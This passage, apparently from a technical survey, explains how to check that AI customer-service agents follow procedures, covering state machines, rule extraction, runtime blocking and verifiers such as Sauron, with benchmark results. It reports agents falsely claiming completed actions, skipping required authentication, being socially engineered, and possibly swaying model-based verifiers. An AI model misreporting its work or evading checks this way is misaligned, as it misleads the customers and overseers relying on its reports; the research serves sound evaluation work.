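- p U q: q happens now or later, and p holds until then.

Suppose the customer is willing to accept the refund, and the agent must get a yes first and then refund exactly once. The rule is

(¬refund U yes) ∧ F refund ∧ ¬F(refund ∧ X F refund).

The first part excludes refunds before the yes, the second requires a refund, and the third excludes a second one.

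Every formula of this kind has an equivalent *state machine*, which has a fixed set of states and moves between them as it processes the events. Four states are enough for this rule.

| State | After a yes | After a refund | After any other event | Verdict if the run ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Ready | Violated | Waiting | fail |
| Ready | Ready | Done | Ready | fail |
| Done | Done | Violated | Done | pass |
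| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | fail |

The machine starts in Waiting. The next table shows how its state changes in run A, which complies with the policy, and in run B, which lacks the customer's yes.

| Event | Run A | State | Run B | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Authenticates the customer | Waiting | Authenticates the customer | Waiting |
| 2 | Reads order 17 | Waiting | Reads order 17 | Waiting |
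| 3 | States the $40 refund | Waiting | Refunds $40 | Violated |
| 4 | Customer says yes | Ready | Sends closing message | Violated |
| 5 | Refunds $40 | Done | | |
| 6 | Sends closing message | Done | | |

Runs A and B end with the same database and closing message, but the machine passes A and fails B. It also passes run D, because reading the order twice doesn't change the state. Run E, in which the agent promises the refund but never issues it, ends in Ready and fails.

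Run B has failed for good by its third event, but Run E could still meet the requirement at any point before it ends, so a program can't mark it as failed until then. Xiao and colleagues distinguish these cases by treating an unmet requirement as pending until the run is over.

Run C, which sends the money to a gift card, passes this machine because the rule doesn't cover where the refund goes, so a second machine has to check that. Xiao and colleagues run one checker per rule, so a report can show which rule the agent broke. A small program compares amounts and other values at each event and sends only true-or-false results to the machine. In one of their tests, the whole check took 0.16 milliseconds per tool call.

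The program that labels the events, not the machine, determines whether the customer said yes. *Concordat* (2026) gives the example of a hurried customer who tells the agent to just do it and stop asking. That isn't consent to a stated change, but a model inclined to be helpful may treat it as consent. If the labeling program makes the same mistake, the machine will pass the run.

### Partial orders instead of fixed sequences

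A simpler method compares the agent's tool calls with a list of expected calls. *AgentTrustCI* (2026) has a strict mode, which requires the two sequences of tool names to be identical, and a relaxed mode, which allows other calls between the expected ones. Run D fails in strict mode because of the extra reading and passes in relaxed mode.

Relaxed matching still requires the listed calls to occur in a fixed sequence. Suppose the shop wants the agent to read the order, check the return deadline and look up the original card before it asks the customer to confirm. If none of these lookups depends on another, the agent can do them in 3! = 6 different sequences, but a list allows only one.

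A *partial order* specifies only the pairs of steps whose order matters. Here, authentication comes before each lookup, each lookup comes before the yes, and the yes comes before the refund, so all six orders pass. *ContractEval* (2026) also adapts the partial order to the request by leaving out branches that don't apply, such as the refund steps when a customer wants an exchange.

A checker that copies its required order of calls from one reference run can be too strict. Elkoussy and Perez generated order rules from reference runs of synthetic tasks, in which agents had to call arithmetic tools in a prescribed pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer 94% of the time but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall sequence. The researchers attribute many such failures to agents batching calls that were meant to run one after another. Batching is harmful if a later call needs an earlier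 result, but otherwise it may be valid.

### Matching write actions to a reference

The benchmark Gaia2 uses a partial order without requiring anyone to write formulas. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, built a simulated phone with email, a calendar, shopping and other applications. For each task, human annotators recorded the *write actions* (those that change something) that a correct run needs, and which of them depend on others. The verifier then applies four tests:

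1. **Consistency:** the agent's write actions must use the same tools, the same number of times, as the reference. IDs and similar arguments must match exactly, while a model judge compares free text such as the body of an email.
2. **Causality:** an action must come after the actions it depends on.
3. **Timing:** if the task sets a time, the action must fall within a tolerance around it.
4. **Completeness:** every reference action must have a match.

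On 450 human-labelled runs, this verifier matched the labels 98% of the time, compared with 72% for a model judge alone.

The verifier lets agents read as much as they like, in any order, but it also can't require them to read anything. At the return desk, an agent that guessed the $40 without opening order 17 would pass. The first test would also reject a valid alternative that reached the same result through different write actions.

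### Rules that pass because nothing happened

The rule "if the agent issues a refund, the customer has said yes" is true of any run without a refund, so an agent that does nothing satisfies it and can look careful. Logicians call a rule satisfied in this way *vacuously* true.

Elkoussy and Perez give each rule a weight and score a run by

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all rules).

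Suppose an agent greets the customer and then stops. Of the six rules in the first table, it breaks only the one that requires a refund. If the rules have equal weight, it scores 1 − 1/6, or 83%.

In a study of software questions, the share of Gemma-4-31B's answers that passed the evidence check rose from 1.6% to 13.1% when agents were told to answer only from retrieved evidence or else refuse. Only 3.4% of its answers were both supported and correct. Most of the newly passing answers were refusals, which passed because they named no files or identifiers for the check to test.

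One remedy is to report untriggered rules separately and leave them out of the score. Another is to add a rule that requires the action when it is due. At the return desk, that rule is G(yes → F refund), because a customer who declines the refund shouldn't receive one. An agent that never asks the customer still satisfies this rule vacuously, but it would fail the outcome check because order 17 would remain unreturned.

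### Where the rules come from

Someone who knows both the policy and the notation can write the rules by hand, but this is slow. Xiao and colleagues have a language model turn each sentence of a policy into a formula with blanks. A program fills the blanks from a fixed list of tests, such as whether or how often the agent called a certain tool. The system then translates the formula back into English for a person to review. Another program looks for sets of rules that no run could satisfy together.

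These checks can't show that a formula matches the policy's meaning, so a reviewer has to compare the two. *NOMOS* makes this easier by storing the exact policy sentence with each rule. Yu and colleagues used similar *rule cards* for CXBench. Each card cites a regulation and states when it applies, what the agent must do and what evidence in the trace would show that the agent did it. Three senior software engineers reviewed every card.

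### AgentPex: rules from the agent's own instructions

AgentPex, the tool by Sharma and colleagues, automates the whole process. A language model reads the agent's standing instructions and the descriptions of its tools, and extracts only rules that they state explicitly. It sorts the rules into four families:

- **Output rules** cover what the agent tells the customer, including required confirmations.
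- **Transition rules** cover order, such as verifying identity before changing an account.
- **Forbidden edges** are pairs of tool calls that must not follow each other.
- **Argument rules** limit the values that the agent may pass to a tool.

AgentPex extracted 68 output rules and 36 transition rules for the airline in τ²-bench. The model also predicts a plan and a final state from the customer's request.

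Model judges then give the trace a score from 0 to 100 for each family, for the predicted plan and final state, and for whether the arguments came from the conversation. Even a forbidden pair of tool calls, which a state machine could detect, goes to a model. The overall score is a *gated minimum*:

S = min( min over c in C of S_c , Σ w_i S_i / Σ w_i ).

The sums cover all the judges' scores S_i, each with a weight w_i of 3, 2 or 1. C is the set of "critical" scores, which have weight 3. The result is the weighted average, capped at the lowest critical score, so high scores elsewhere can't make up for a critical failure.

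The scores for the output rules and the predicted plan are always critical, but the score for the transition rules is not. Suppose these are the only three scores, with weights 3, 3 and 2. If the plan score is 40 and the others are 100, the average is 77.5 and the cap reduces it to 40. If the transition score is 40 instead, the average is 85 and no cap applies. An agent can therefore lose more for departing from a plan that a model guessed than for breaking a sequence that the company wrote down.

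Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 traces from τ²-bench. The 58 fully rewarded runs were by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 48 of them (83%) contained a violation. Of the 723 violations in all that model's traces, 449 were of the rule against combining a tool call with a message to the customer. The model broke this rule in 128 of its 140 traces, so this rule alone could explain most of the 83%.

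The violation is real, not an error by the model judges. Xiao and colleagues used state machines to check τ²-bench traces against 37 rules and found that 97% to 99% of the successful runs by a later model, Claude 3.7, broke the same rule. Claude 3.7 succeeded in all four attempts on 25% to 60% of tasks, depending on the domain, but on none when all four also had to be free of violations. Because nearly every successful run broke one formatting rule, the zero is weak evidence about whether the agent treated customers properly.

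More serious violations were much rarer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet skipped a check on its own changes 30 times and did arithmetic without the required calculator 11 times. o4-mini never broke the formatting rule, but it was the only model to change accounts without the required authentication, which it did seven times. It also had the highest average score of the three models (62.9, compared with 57.6 for Claude), so a developer who chose an agent by average score would have picked the one with the most worrying fault.

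People reviewed 13 of the violations that the output judge had flagged and found no false alarms. With so few cases, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 20%. Some rules belong to two families, so a single mistake can lower the score twice.

### Forbid, Order, Ground and Scope

Keeping types of rule apart makes it easier to see what each check needs. Nordic APIs' *From Outcomes to Procedures*, the summary of a conference talk, describes four types of *procedure contract*. It reports the same range of false passes that Cao and colleagues found in τ-bench. At the return desk, the contracts could look like this:

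| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid | What must never happen | Forbid(refund to an account other than the original card) |
| Order | What must come before what | Order(customer's yes, refund) |
| Ground | What the agent may tell the customer | Ground(stated amount, order record) |
| Scope | What the agent has authority to do | Scope(refunds, orders of the authenticated customer) |

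The types concern relationships between what the agent observes, does and communicates. The first four factors in the gate that Cao and colleagues applied to τ-bench also concern such relationships.

A program can often check Forbid and Scope from tool calls and their arguments. It always has to interpret a message to check Ground, and it has to do the same for Order when one of the steps is a spoken yes. Because none of the four requires a step to occur, an agent that does nothing could satisfy every contract in the table, so the contracts also need an outcome check.

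### Using the same rule to block an action

A state machine can also check a run while it is in progress. If it processes each tool call before the software executes it, it can stop run B at the refund. It can't stop run E this way, because the agent's fault there is failing to issue a refund. It can only remind the agent, before the conversation closes, that the refund is still due.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for such rules. Each has a *trigger*, a *check* and an *enforcement*. A rule for the return desk could be:

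```
rule @refund_needs_consent
trigger issue_refund
check !customer_said_yes
enforce stop
end
```

When the agent is about to issue a refund, the system runs the check. The exclamation mark means "not", so if the customer hasn't said yes, the run stops. A rule can instead hand the decision to a person, trigger a preset action or prompt the model to reconsider. The difficult part is `customer_said_yes`, a separate function that a person or a model has to write.

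Without the rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in any one category, and with them it carried out none. Its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same hazards, so the test shows that rules in this language can express and block known hazards. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the robot's rules from examples, 95.6% of the rules' interventions were correct (precision), and they caught 71.0% of the hazards (recall).

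Blocking can also make an agent less useful. Xiao and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent to compare ways of enforcing a procedure on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks that the procedure either permits or forbids.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
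| State machines | 90% | 98% |

The state machines were as safe as the second model and blocked far less legitimate work. But SOPBench gives them an advantage because it supplies each procedure as an explicit graph of constraints, while most companies have their procedures only in prose.

What the program does after it blocks a call also affects the results. Elkoussy and Perez tried a mild version that warns the agent but lets the call through if the agent repeats it, and compliance improved for five of seven models. A harsher version, which ended the run after repeated violations, gave the worst results for four of the seven because the agents had no chance to recover. In a real shop, ending a run halfway could also leave an order marked as returned but not refunded.

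### Guiding the agent through the procedure

A check on the refund call comes too late for some violations. If the agent tells the customer "$40" before opening the order, blocking the refund doesn't undo the statement. More generally, *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) proves that even a perfect checker can guarantee a valid procedure only if it runs before every action that could be the agent's first departure from that procedure.

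Their system, PolicyGuide, is meant to keep the agent following the policy from the start. A language model converts the policy into a graph of steps and branches, and the researchers check the graph by hand. Each time the customer sends a message, a second model finds the agent's position in the graph, advances to the first step that the trace doesn't show to be complete, and tells the agent what to do next. At the return desk, it might tell an agent that has just read order 17 to state the $40 and ask the customer for a yes.

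To measure compliance, two of the researchers independently wrote down the required order of events for 40 telecom tasks from τ²-bench, then resolved the differences between their versions. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 four times on each task, with no guide, with PolicyGuide, and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system that checks only calls that change data. A run was *process-valid* if it passed both the outcome check and every applicable check on the procedure. The counts of outcome passes below are calculated from the published percentages.

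| System | Outcome passes (of 160) | Process-valid runs | Outcome passes that broke the procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guide | 79 | 28 (17.5%) | 51 |
| PolicyGuard | 88 | 21 (13.1%) | 67 |
| PolicyGuide | 142 | 90 (56.2%) | 52 |

PolicyGuide more than tripled the number of process-valid runs, partly by helping the agent finish more tasks. The number of false passes hardly changed, but their share of outcome passes fell from 65% to 37%. PolicyGuard's poor result fits the theory, because much of telecom support is diagnosing a fault and instructing the customer, and a check on data changes does not cover those steps.

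Both the graph and the second model seem necessary. On the same tasks, the share that passed the outcome check in all four runs was 25% without a guide and 67.5% with PolicyGuide. It was only 32.5% when the agent had the graph in its own instructions and no second model, and 35% when the second model had the policy as plain text. In retail, where few rules concern the order of steps, PolicyGuide made no significant difference.

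PolicyGuide advises the agent but can't guarantee compliance. The system blocks the agent's first attempt at an unauthorised change, but an immediate second attempt will succeed. The guide also costs about $0.40 per conversation.

### When the enforced rule is also part of the score

In CXBench's usual arrangement, which Yu and colleagues call *mediated submission*, the software submits a draft once the customer has confirmed it. To see whether this improves compliance, they compared it with *direct submission*, in which GPT-5.4 had to obtain the confirmation and submit the request itself.

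The procedure check favored mediated submission. It included rules about how submission should work, among them a ban on submission by the agent, so an agent in the direct mode could hardly submit anything without breaking a rule. With mediated submission, 25 of 120 runs (20.8%) passed both the outcome and the procedure check, compared with only one (0.8%) with direct submission.

When Yu and colleagues rescored the traces without the rules about the submission mechanism, the figure for direct submission rose to 18.3%. The remaining 2.5-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 10 points in favour of mediated submission to 5 points against it.

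Mediated submission prevents unconfirmed requests, but the experiment gives no good evidence that it makes the agent more likely to meet the other requirements, such as giving a legal notice. PolicyGuide's result is more convincing on this point because the researchers judged its runs by an order of events they worked out separately from the graph that guided the agent.

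## What evidence does a procedure check need, and how accurate are model judges?

To check that the customer said yes before the agent issued the refund, a program or a model judge needs a record of both events and their order. Most systems log the messages and tool calls and save the final state separately. Some facts appear only in the log or only in the final state, and a verifier can find others only by comparing the two.

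| Where the fact is | At the return desk |
|---|---|
| Final state | Order 17 counts as returned, and the payment table holds a $40 credit |
| Trace | The agent read the order before quoting $40, and the customer said yes before the refund |
| Comparison of the two | The refund that the agent announced, or that the tool reported as successful, really is in the payment table |

Comparing the log with the database matters when a tool call fails silently. If the refund tool returns "success" but no credit arrives, the log shows a completed refund, while the payment table shows that the money is missing but not whether the agent or the software was at fault.

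### What the record must contain

The environment should write the record, because an agent could make false entries. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (Orzechowski, Słota and Kitowski, 2026) applies this rule to agents that copy and delete files across several storage sites. An operator sets the condition for success before the agent starts. A program outside the agent's session then reads the storage service every three seconds until a deadline. It returns "fulfilled", "violated" or, if it can't read the state, "not determined".

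The record should also be append-only, meaning new entries never replace old ones. Otherwise an agent could undo a forbidden change and leave no sign of it. Orzechowski and colleagues keep a missed deadline on record as a violation even if a second attempt succeeds.

A procedure check needs a record of the agent's reads and searches, even though they change nothing. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked whether anyone wrote a review of an incident. "No" may be correct, but the agent can't know that if it searched only the ticket system and the company keeps such reviews elsewhere. Its software checks which sources the agent searched, and whether the person it was acting for had access to them at the time. In one case study, two model judges each gave a plausible answer at least 0.85 out of 1, but GroundEval gave it 0 because the agent had never opened the document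 the answer depended on.

A model judge needs complete tool results. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested a safeguard on τ²-bench in which a model reviewed each change before the agent made it. The reviewing model saw only the first 800 characters of each message, and 59% of tool results in the retail domain were longer than that. In one retail run, the order's status appeared at character 950, and the model rejected a legitimate change five times, mostly because it could not confirm the status. In another run, the software had cut the customer's authentication when shortening the conversation, so the model rejected legitimate requests until the agent gave up.

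Even a complete record can contain false data. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, altered the results of successful tool calls, for instance by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. This lowered the success rates of GPT-based agents by 26 to 39 percentage points. Suppose the return desk's lookup tool wrongly gave $60 as the price of order 17. An agent that quoted and refunded $60 would satisfy the rule that amounts must come from data already read. Only a comparison with the shop's order table would expose the error. Tao and Yin log both the original and the altered result, so they can trace a wrong answer to the false data.

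### The agent's report is a claim to test

Agents often report work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 runs from τ²-bench. In nearly half of the failed airline and retail runs, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action that had not taken place. The share was only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check the result independently.

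Model judges were poor at spotting these false reports. Advani measured them by *AUROC*, the probability that a judge rates a random false report as more suspicious than a random true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Five judges with five different prompts never scored above 0.65, even when given the task's full specification. Confident closing language made the judges rate completion as more likely, whether or not the agent had finished. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

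A judge can also reject successful runs. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), a small model read full τ-bench conversations and flagged 97% of the runs as failures, including all 64 successes. Success in τ-bench depends on the final database, but the judge had only the conversation.

### How Sauron checks a claim

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, October 2026) presents Sauron, a verifier that relies on a claim only after a separate check against its source. The researchers are at the University of Arizona and Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models. Sauron receives the user's request, the agent's final answer, the final state, the trace and a list of criteria, and marks each criterion "met" or "unmet".

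In the paper's main example, a user asks an assistant to track February's spending and update a report on a house fund. The agent replies only that it has updated the report, but the trace has 51 events and there are 30 criteria to check. One criterion is that the stored savings goal is $20,000, which a judge can check from the final state. Another is that the agent consulted the Chase bank account before reporting the total, which a judge can check only from the trace. A third is that the Amazon total in the report matches the account data, and the agent fails it because the report gives $1,147 while the data it retrieved gives $1,832.48.

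Sauron works in six steps:

1. **Plan.** A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short guide to the run. The guide can't serve as evidence.
2. **Search.** For each group, an *investigator* model queries the trace and the state. The queries are *bounded*: each returns a limited excerpt, so the investigator never has to read the whole trace.
3. **Claim.** The investigator proposes a claim with its type and a *source locator*, such as the path to the stored savings goal or the number of an event.
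4. **Verify.** A separate *evidence verifier* retrieves the source. It compares exact values by program. For a claim that needs interpretation, it calls a model that sees only the claim and the cited passage. If a claim fails, the investigator receives the reason and can revise it.
5. **Decide.** The investigator proposes a verdict, which another component accepts only if verified claims support it.
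6. **Keep a receipt.** Each verdict comes with the claims and sources behind it, so a person can retrace the decision.

At the return desk, the investigator might claim that the customer approved the $40 in event 8 and that the refund came in event 9. The model would check the first claim, and the program would check the second.

If the investigator runs out of budget, Sauron marks the remaining criteria as unmet and notes that evidence was missing. A training pipeline that ignored the note would penalise the agent for the verifier's unfinished search. A third verdict, like the one in Orzechowski and colleagues' system, would avoid this.

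### Results on 2,586 criteria

Sanayei and colleagues compared Sauron with four existing verifiers on 100 runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 acted as a personal assistant. Two people labelled each of the 2,586 criteria. They agreed on 95% of them, and a senior annotator resolved the rest. The outcome accounts for 2,175 criteria and the process for 411, which here include whether the agent's claims match its actions.

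The main measure is F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Scoring treats "unmet" as the positive class, so a verifier scores well if it flags the unmet criteria without also flagging met ones. All five verifiers used GPT-5.6 Sol for the results below.

| Verifier | What it can inspect besides the final answer | F1, process | F1, outcome | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | State and trace | 0.97 | 0.96 | $298 |
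| Gandalf | State | 0.90 | 0.93 | $388 |
| Archipelago | State before and after the run | 0.88 | 0.93 | $2,058 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and trace | 0.82 | 0.46 | $235 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.77 | 0.61 | $76 |

Averaged over eight underlying models, Sauron led Gandalf by 0.07 on process criteria (0.94 to 0.87) but by only 0.01 on outcome criteria (0.93 to 0.92).

Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol disagreed with the human labels on 65 criteria, and the researchers read every case. In 48, Sauron read the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one criterion required a report to give the next billing date as May 22, 2026, and Sauron marked it unmet because the report left out the year. All but three of the disagreements were about what the criterion meant rather than what had happened in the run.

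### Why a judge without the trace scored 0.90

Gandalf has no access to the agent's actions, yet it reached 0.90 on criteria about those actions. Sanayei and colleagues suggest this is because some actions leave evidence in the final state and, in other cases, a judge can infer from the final answer whether the agent met the criterion.

This inference works only while the agent's answers are mostly honest, so the researchers built a second test with 637 pairs of runs. One run in each pair contains a planted fault, such as a missing tool call or a false claim, and the other is a matching control without that fault. The test includes 13 types of fault, several of which imitate an agent gaming its reward.

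| Verifier | Faults detected | False alarms on controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sauron | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |
| Autorubric with full trace | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf with full trace | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 78% | 42% | 0.36 |
| Gandalf | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Archipelago | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| Autorubric | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |

Without the trace, Gandalf barely distinguished the faulty runs from the controls. Many of the planted faults change only the trace, so in those pairs Gandalf received the same evidence for both runs.

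### Why the full trace didn't close the gap

Gandalf and Autorubric improved greatly when given the whole trace but still trailed Sauron. Sanayei and colleagues conclude that access to the trace isn't enough. The results by type of fault suggest that Autorubric trailed simply because it still had no access to the final state.

Two of the 13 fault types depend on the state. In one, a stored value contradicts the trace, and in the other, a tool reported a change that is missing from the state. On these two types, Autorubric scored −0.94 and −0.20 respectively, while Sauron scored 0.90 and 1.00. On the other eleven, the published averages imply a mean of about 0.94 for Autorubric and 0.95 for Sauron. The −0.94 may partly reflect the scoring, which counts an abstention as an error on both runs, so a verifier that always abstained would score −1 on any fault type.

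Gandalf's scores are better evidence for the researchers' conclusion. It had both the state and the trace, but scored −0.27 and −0.10 on the same two types, compared with about 0.83 on the rest. Agent-as-a-Judge also had both and did even worse.

Sanayei and colleagues then tested Sauron with parts removed. On a smaller set of 860 decisions, F1 fell by 0.15 without the trace and by 0.03 without the separate check on claims. Giving the investigator the whole trace instead of using bounded queries raised F1 by 0.01 and tripled the cost, so the queries mainly save money.

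Sauron's developers ran this comparison themselves, on an internal collection of runs by a single agent, and mostly left the rival systems at their default settings. The planted faults are tidier than an agent's own mistakes. On TRAIL, a public set of real agent errors, Sauron again beat its rivals, but its F1 was only 0.53 on general assistant tasks and 0.68 on software tasks. It identified both the location and the category of 44% of the errors in the assistant tasks and 10% in the software tasks. The developers haven't used Sauron as a reward in training, and they warn that an agent could still mislead its model-based checks by writing text to sway the verifier.

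### Evidence can be present and still not support the verdict

A simpler kind of check tests only whether the agent supplied evidence in the required form. *Evaluation Theater* tried one in a simulated security team, where agents built on eight models sometimes changed their verdict on a case. The change was justified in 144 runs, and in 49 the agent had been manipulated through social engineering. The check gave all 193 runs a perfect score. Some of the manipulated agents had written down their suspicions before giving in. A measure based on the content of the agents' answers separated justified changes from manipulated ones well, with an AUROC of 0.934.

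One reduced version of Sauron used a similar check. It accepted any interpretive claim whose source it could retrieve, whether or not the source supported the claim. Skipping the test for support lowered F1 by only 0.03, probably because Sauron's investigator has no reason to deceive. A check has to be stricter when the agent under test chooses the evidence.

### Asking for one verdict on the whole run

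Many companies ask a model for a single pass or fail instead of a verdict on each criterion. Im studied such judges on 2,160 airline and retail runs from τ²-bench. The main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, assessed each run twice and gave the same verdict both times on 98.2% of them, but it agreed with the benchmark's outcome check on only 56.2%, so its mistakes were mostly consistent.

Two people labelled 120 of the runs. In 11, the agent had made a change that the policy forbade, such as cancelling a reservation that had to be kept. In 55, they found nothing wrong. Im also ran stronger judges on these runs, along with a simple program that checks only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred.

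| Verifier | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple program | 0 | 2 |

The policy made no useful difference to the weaker judges. When given the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol caught every forbidden change but also failed 40 of the 55 correct runs. Some of those 40 verdicts may have been right about the procedure, because the annotators judged compliance by the final state and ignored missteps the agent later corrected.

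The program did well because, unlike the judges, it had information on whether each task called for a change. It can't check whether a change was correct, so it passed 25 runs in which the agent made an expected change with the wrong content or at the wrong time.

A judge's accuracy depends on its instructions as well as the evidence it sees. In Mohammadi's simulated refund desk, a judge that saw every step and was told to check each one flagged every planted fault that left the closing message unchanged, and none of the 100 clean runs. When the same judge saw every step but was told to assess only the closing message, the gap between its flag rates on those faults and on the matching clean runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69.

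A judge that checks an agent's steps can still miss false claims in the agent's message. Mohammadi added one of four invented promises to otherwise correct replies, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription when the trace showed no cancellation. The judge caught one of the four promises every time, but caught the other three only once in 42 runs. At the return desk, the agent's closing message would therefore need a separate check.

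Mohammadi's experiment also shows that a detection rate can be misleading without a comparison to clean runs. When faults left the reply unchanged, a judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of them, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often because its input was identical, so it had not detected any of these faults.

### How small errors add up

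Published accuracy figures often describe single judgments. Cao and colleagues, for instance, confirmed 89.3% of 150 judgments by their model judge. But a strict procedure check combines many judgments and fails the run if any is negative.

The arithmetic is the same as for an agent that breaks each rule with a small, independent probability. If a run obeys all m rules, and the verifier wrongly reports a violation of each with probability a, the run passes with probability

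(1 − a)^m.

With 20 rules and a false-alarm rate of 2% each, that is 0.98^20, or 67%. A third of fully compliant runs would fail.

| Rules | a = 1% | a = 2% | a = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96% | 92% | 81% |
| 20 | 82% | 67% | 36% |
| 50 | 61% | 36% | 8% |

A careless agent and a slightly inaccurate verifier can produce the same failure rate, so the rate alone doesn't show which is at fault. Tests that require several consecutive passes make the problem worse, because even a perfect agent would pass four such runs in a row only 20% of the time.

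Real errors aren't independent. If all the false alarms fell on the same few runs, 98% of compliant runs would pass, and if no two fell on the same run, 60% would. The 67% figure, which assumes independence, is near the bottom of that range.

A good verifier can realistically have a 2% rate of wrongly failing satisfied criteria. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron wrongly failed 44 of roughly 1,800, or about 2.4%. The runs had 26 criteria on average. If errors were independent at that rate, a run that satisfied all 26 criteria would pass all of them only 53% of the time.

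False alarms that compound across rules may also help explain why GPT-5.6 Sol marked 40 of 55 correct runs as failures once it had the policy. A false-alarm rate of 2% on each of about 64 rules would be enough to produce that result, and AgentPex extracted more rules than that from the airline policy alone.

### Which rules should be able to fail a run

One remedy is to sort the rules by severity and let only the serious ones fail a run. If 4 of the 20 rules at the return desk are serious, such as those about the customer's consent and the original card, 92% of compliant runs pass at the same 2% error rate per rule. The other 16 can count toward a separate score, where one false alarm has little effect.

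Another is to use a program wherever the log contains enough information to decide whether a rule was followed. If programs handle 15 of the 20 rules without false alarms and a model judges the other five, 90% of compliant runs pass. Rules about the order of events are good candidates, because a program can compare the positions of two logged events. Sauron's worst result on the planted faults, 0.69, came from tool calls moved to the wrong place in the sequence.

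Programs don't always do better than models, however. When Sanayei and colleagues replaced Sauron's mechanical checks with model calls, its F1 didn't change, perhaps because few claims in that test were exact. Programs also miss faults that no rule covers. Mohammadi's eight rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types, which were the invented promises and an unnecessary lookup in place of reading the policy.

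### What people still need to read

People should read a sample of both passing and failing runs. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) reviewed conversations with their company's food-ordering agent. The automatic gate had caught 2 of the 9 recurring problems in one batch, and none of the 23 defects in a batch of 100 conversations.

The model judge had flagged much of this. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about mishandled confirmations or shopping carts. Its form had only three categories, none of them suitable, and 113 of the notes ended up under "brand voice". The gate did not use the form and failed a conversation only when the software broke down or a fixed test failed. The 0 out of 23 therefore reflects the pipeline's design more than the judge's ability, which only a human reading revealed.

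If people have measured a verifier's errors, they can correct the violation rate it reports, as in the earlier estimate for CXBench. Zhang and colleagues point out that no correction can recover the true rate from a gate that never flags anything, because it always reports zero.

Measuring a small false-alarm rate takes many compliant runs. Mohammadi's result of 0 false alarms in 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs contained a fault, nearly half of the judge's flags could be wrong. To show with 95% confidence that a rule's false-alarm rate is below 2%, a developer needs about 150 compliant runs with no false alarms.

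Human labels are also less reliable when the question is broad. Im's two annotators agreed on whether a run complied with the policy in only 65% of cases, and in 74% after they met to settle the criteria. Their final agreement was low after correction for chance (κ = 0.31). The annotators for Sauron's test agreed on 95% of their narrower criteria. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that auditors should judge one specific rule at a time and settle its wording first.

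## How can a pipeline generate tasks whose verifiers check the procedure?

A pipeline can generate a procedure check only if it has a procedure to start from. CXBench starts from rule cards that cite regulations. Of three other systems, one starts from rules written as code, one from a chain of tool calls that has already worked, and one from laboratory protocols. The starting point largely determines whether a check enforces a real requirement or only requires the steps the generator happened to take.

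### Rules first, then test cases

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether customer-service agents follow standard operating procedures, an organisation's fixed instructions for routine work. It has 167 tools and more than 900 test cases in seven fields: banking, healthcare, hotels, libraries, online markets, universities and American motor-vehicle offices. The first version, *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), had five of these fields and 663 cases.

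People write the rules. For each action a customer might request, such as renewing a vehicle's registration, they list the conditions that must hold and the tools that can verify each one. An action may depend on one condition, all of several, any one of several, or several that the agent must verify in a fixed order. The rules exist both as text for the agent and as code for the verifier.

The pipeline then chooses which conditions should hold in each case. If a refund requires that the shop has delivered the order and that the return deadline hasn't passed, a case might meet the first condition but not the second. GPT-4o writes a customer request and a starting database to match, and the pipeline executes the case to confirm the expected result. Each case cost $0.014 on average. Many cases call for a refusal, so an agent can't do well by granting every request.

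A run passes only if it meets three tests:

1. **Permissibility:** whenever the agent takes an action with conditions attached, those conditions hold at that moment.
2. **Database result:** the final database matches the one that the rule-enforcing code produces.
3. **Completeness:** the agent has already verified every condition that the action depends on. The verifier checks this against a directed graph that links each action to the lookups it needs.

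The third test catches lucky guesses. If an agent refunds order 17 without looking up the deadline, and the deadline happens not to have passed, the refund is allowed and the database is correct, so only the graph reveals the missing lookup. Such faults were the most common error in the first version, ahead of wrong decisions about whether to act and wrong final databases.

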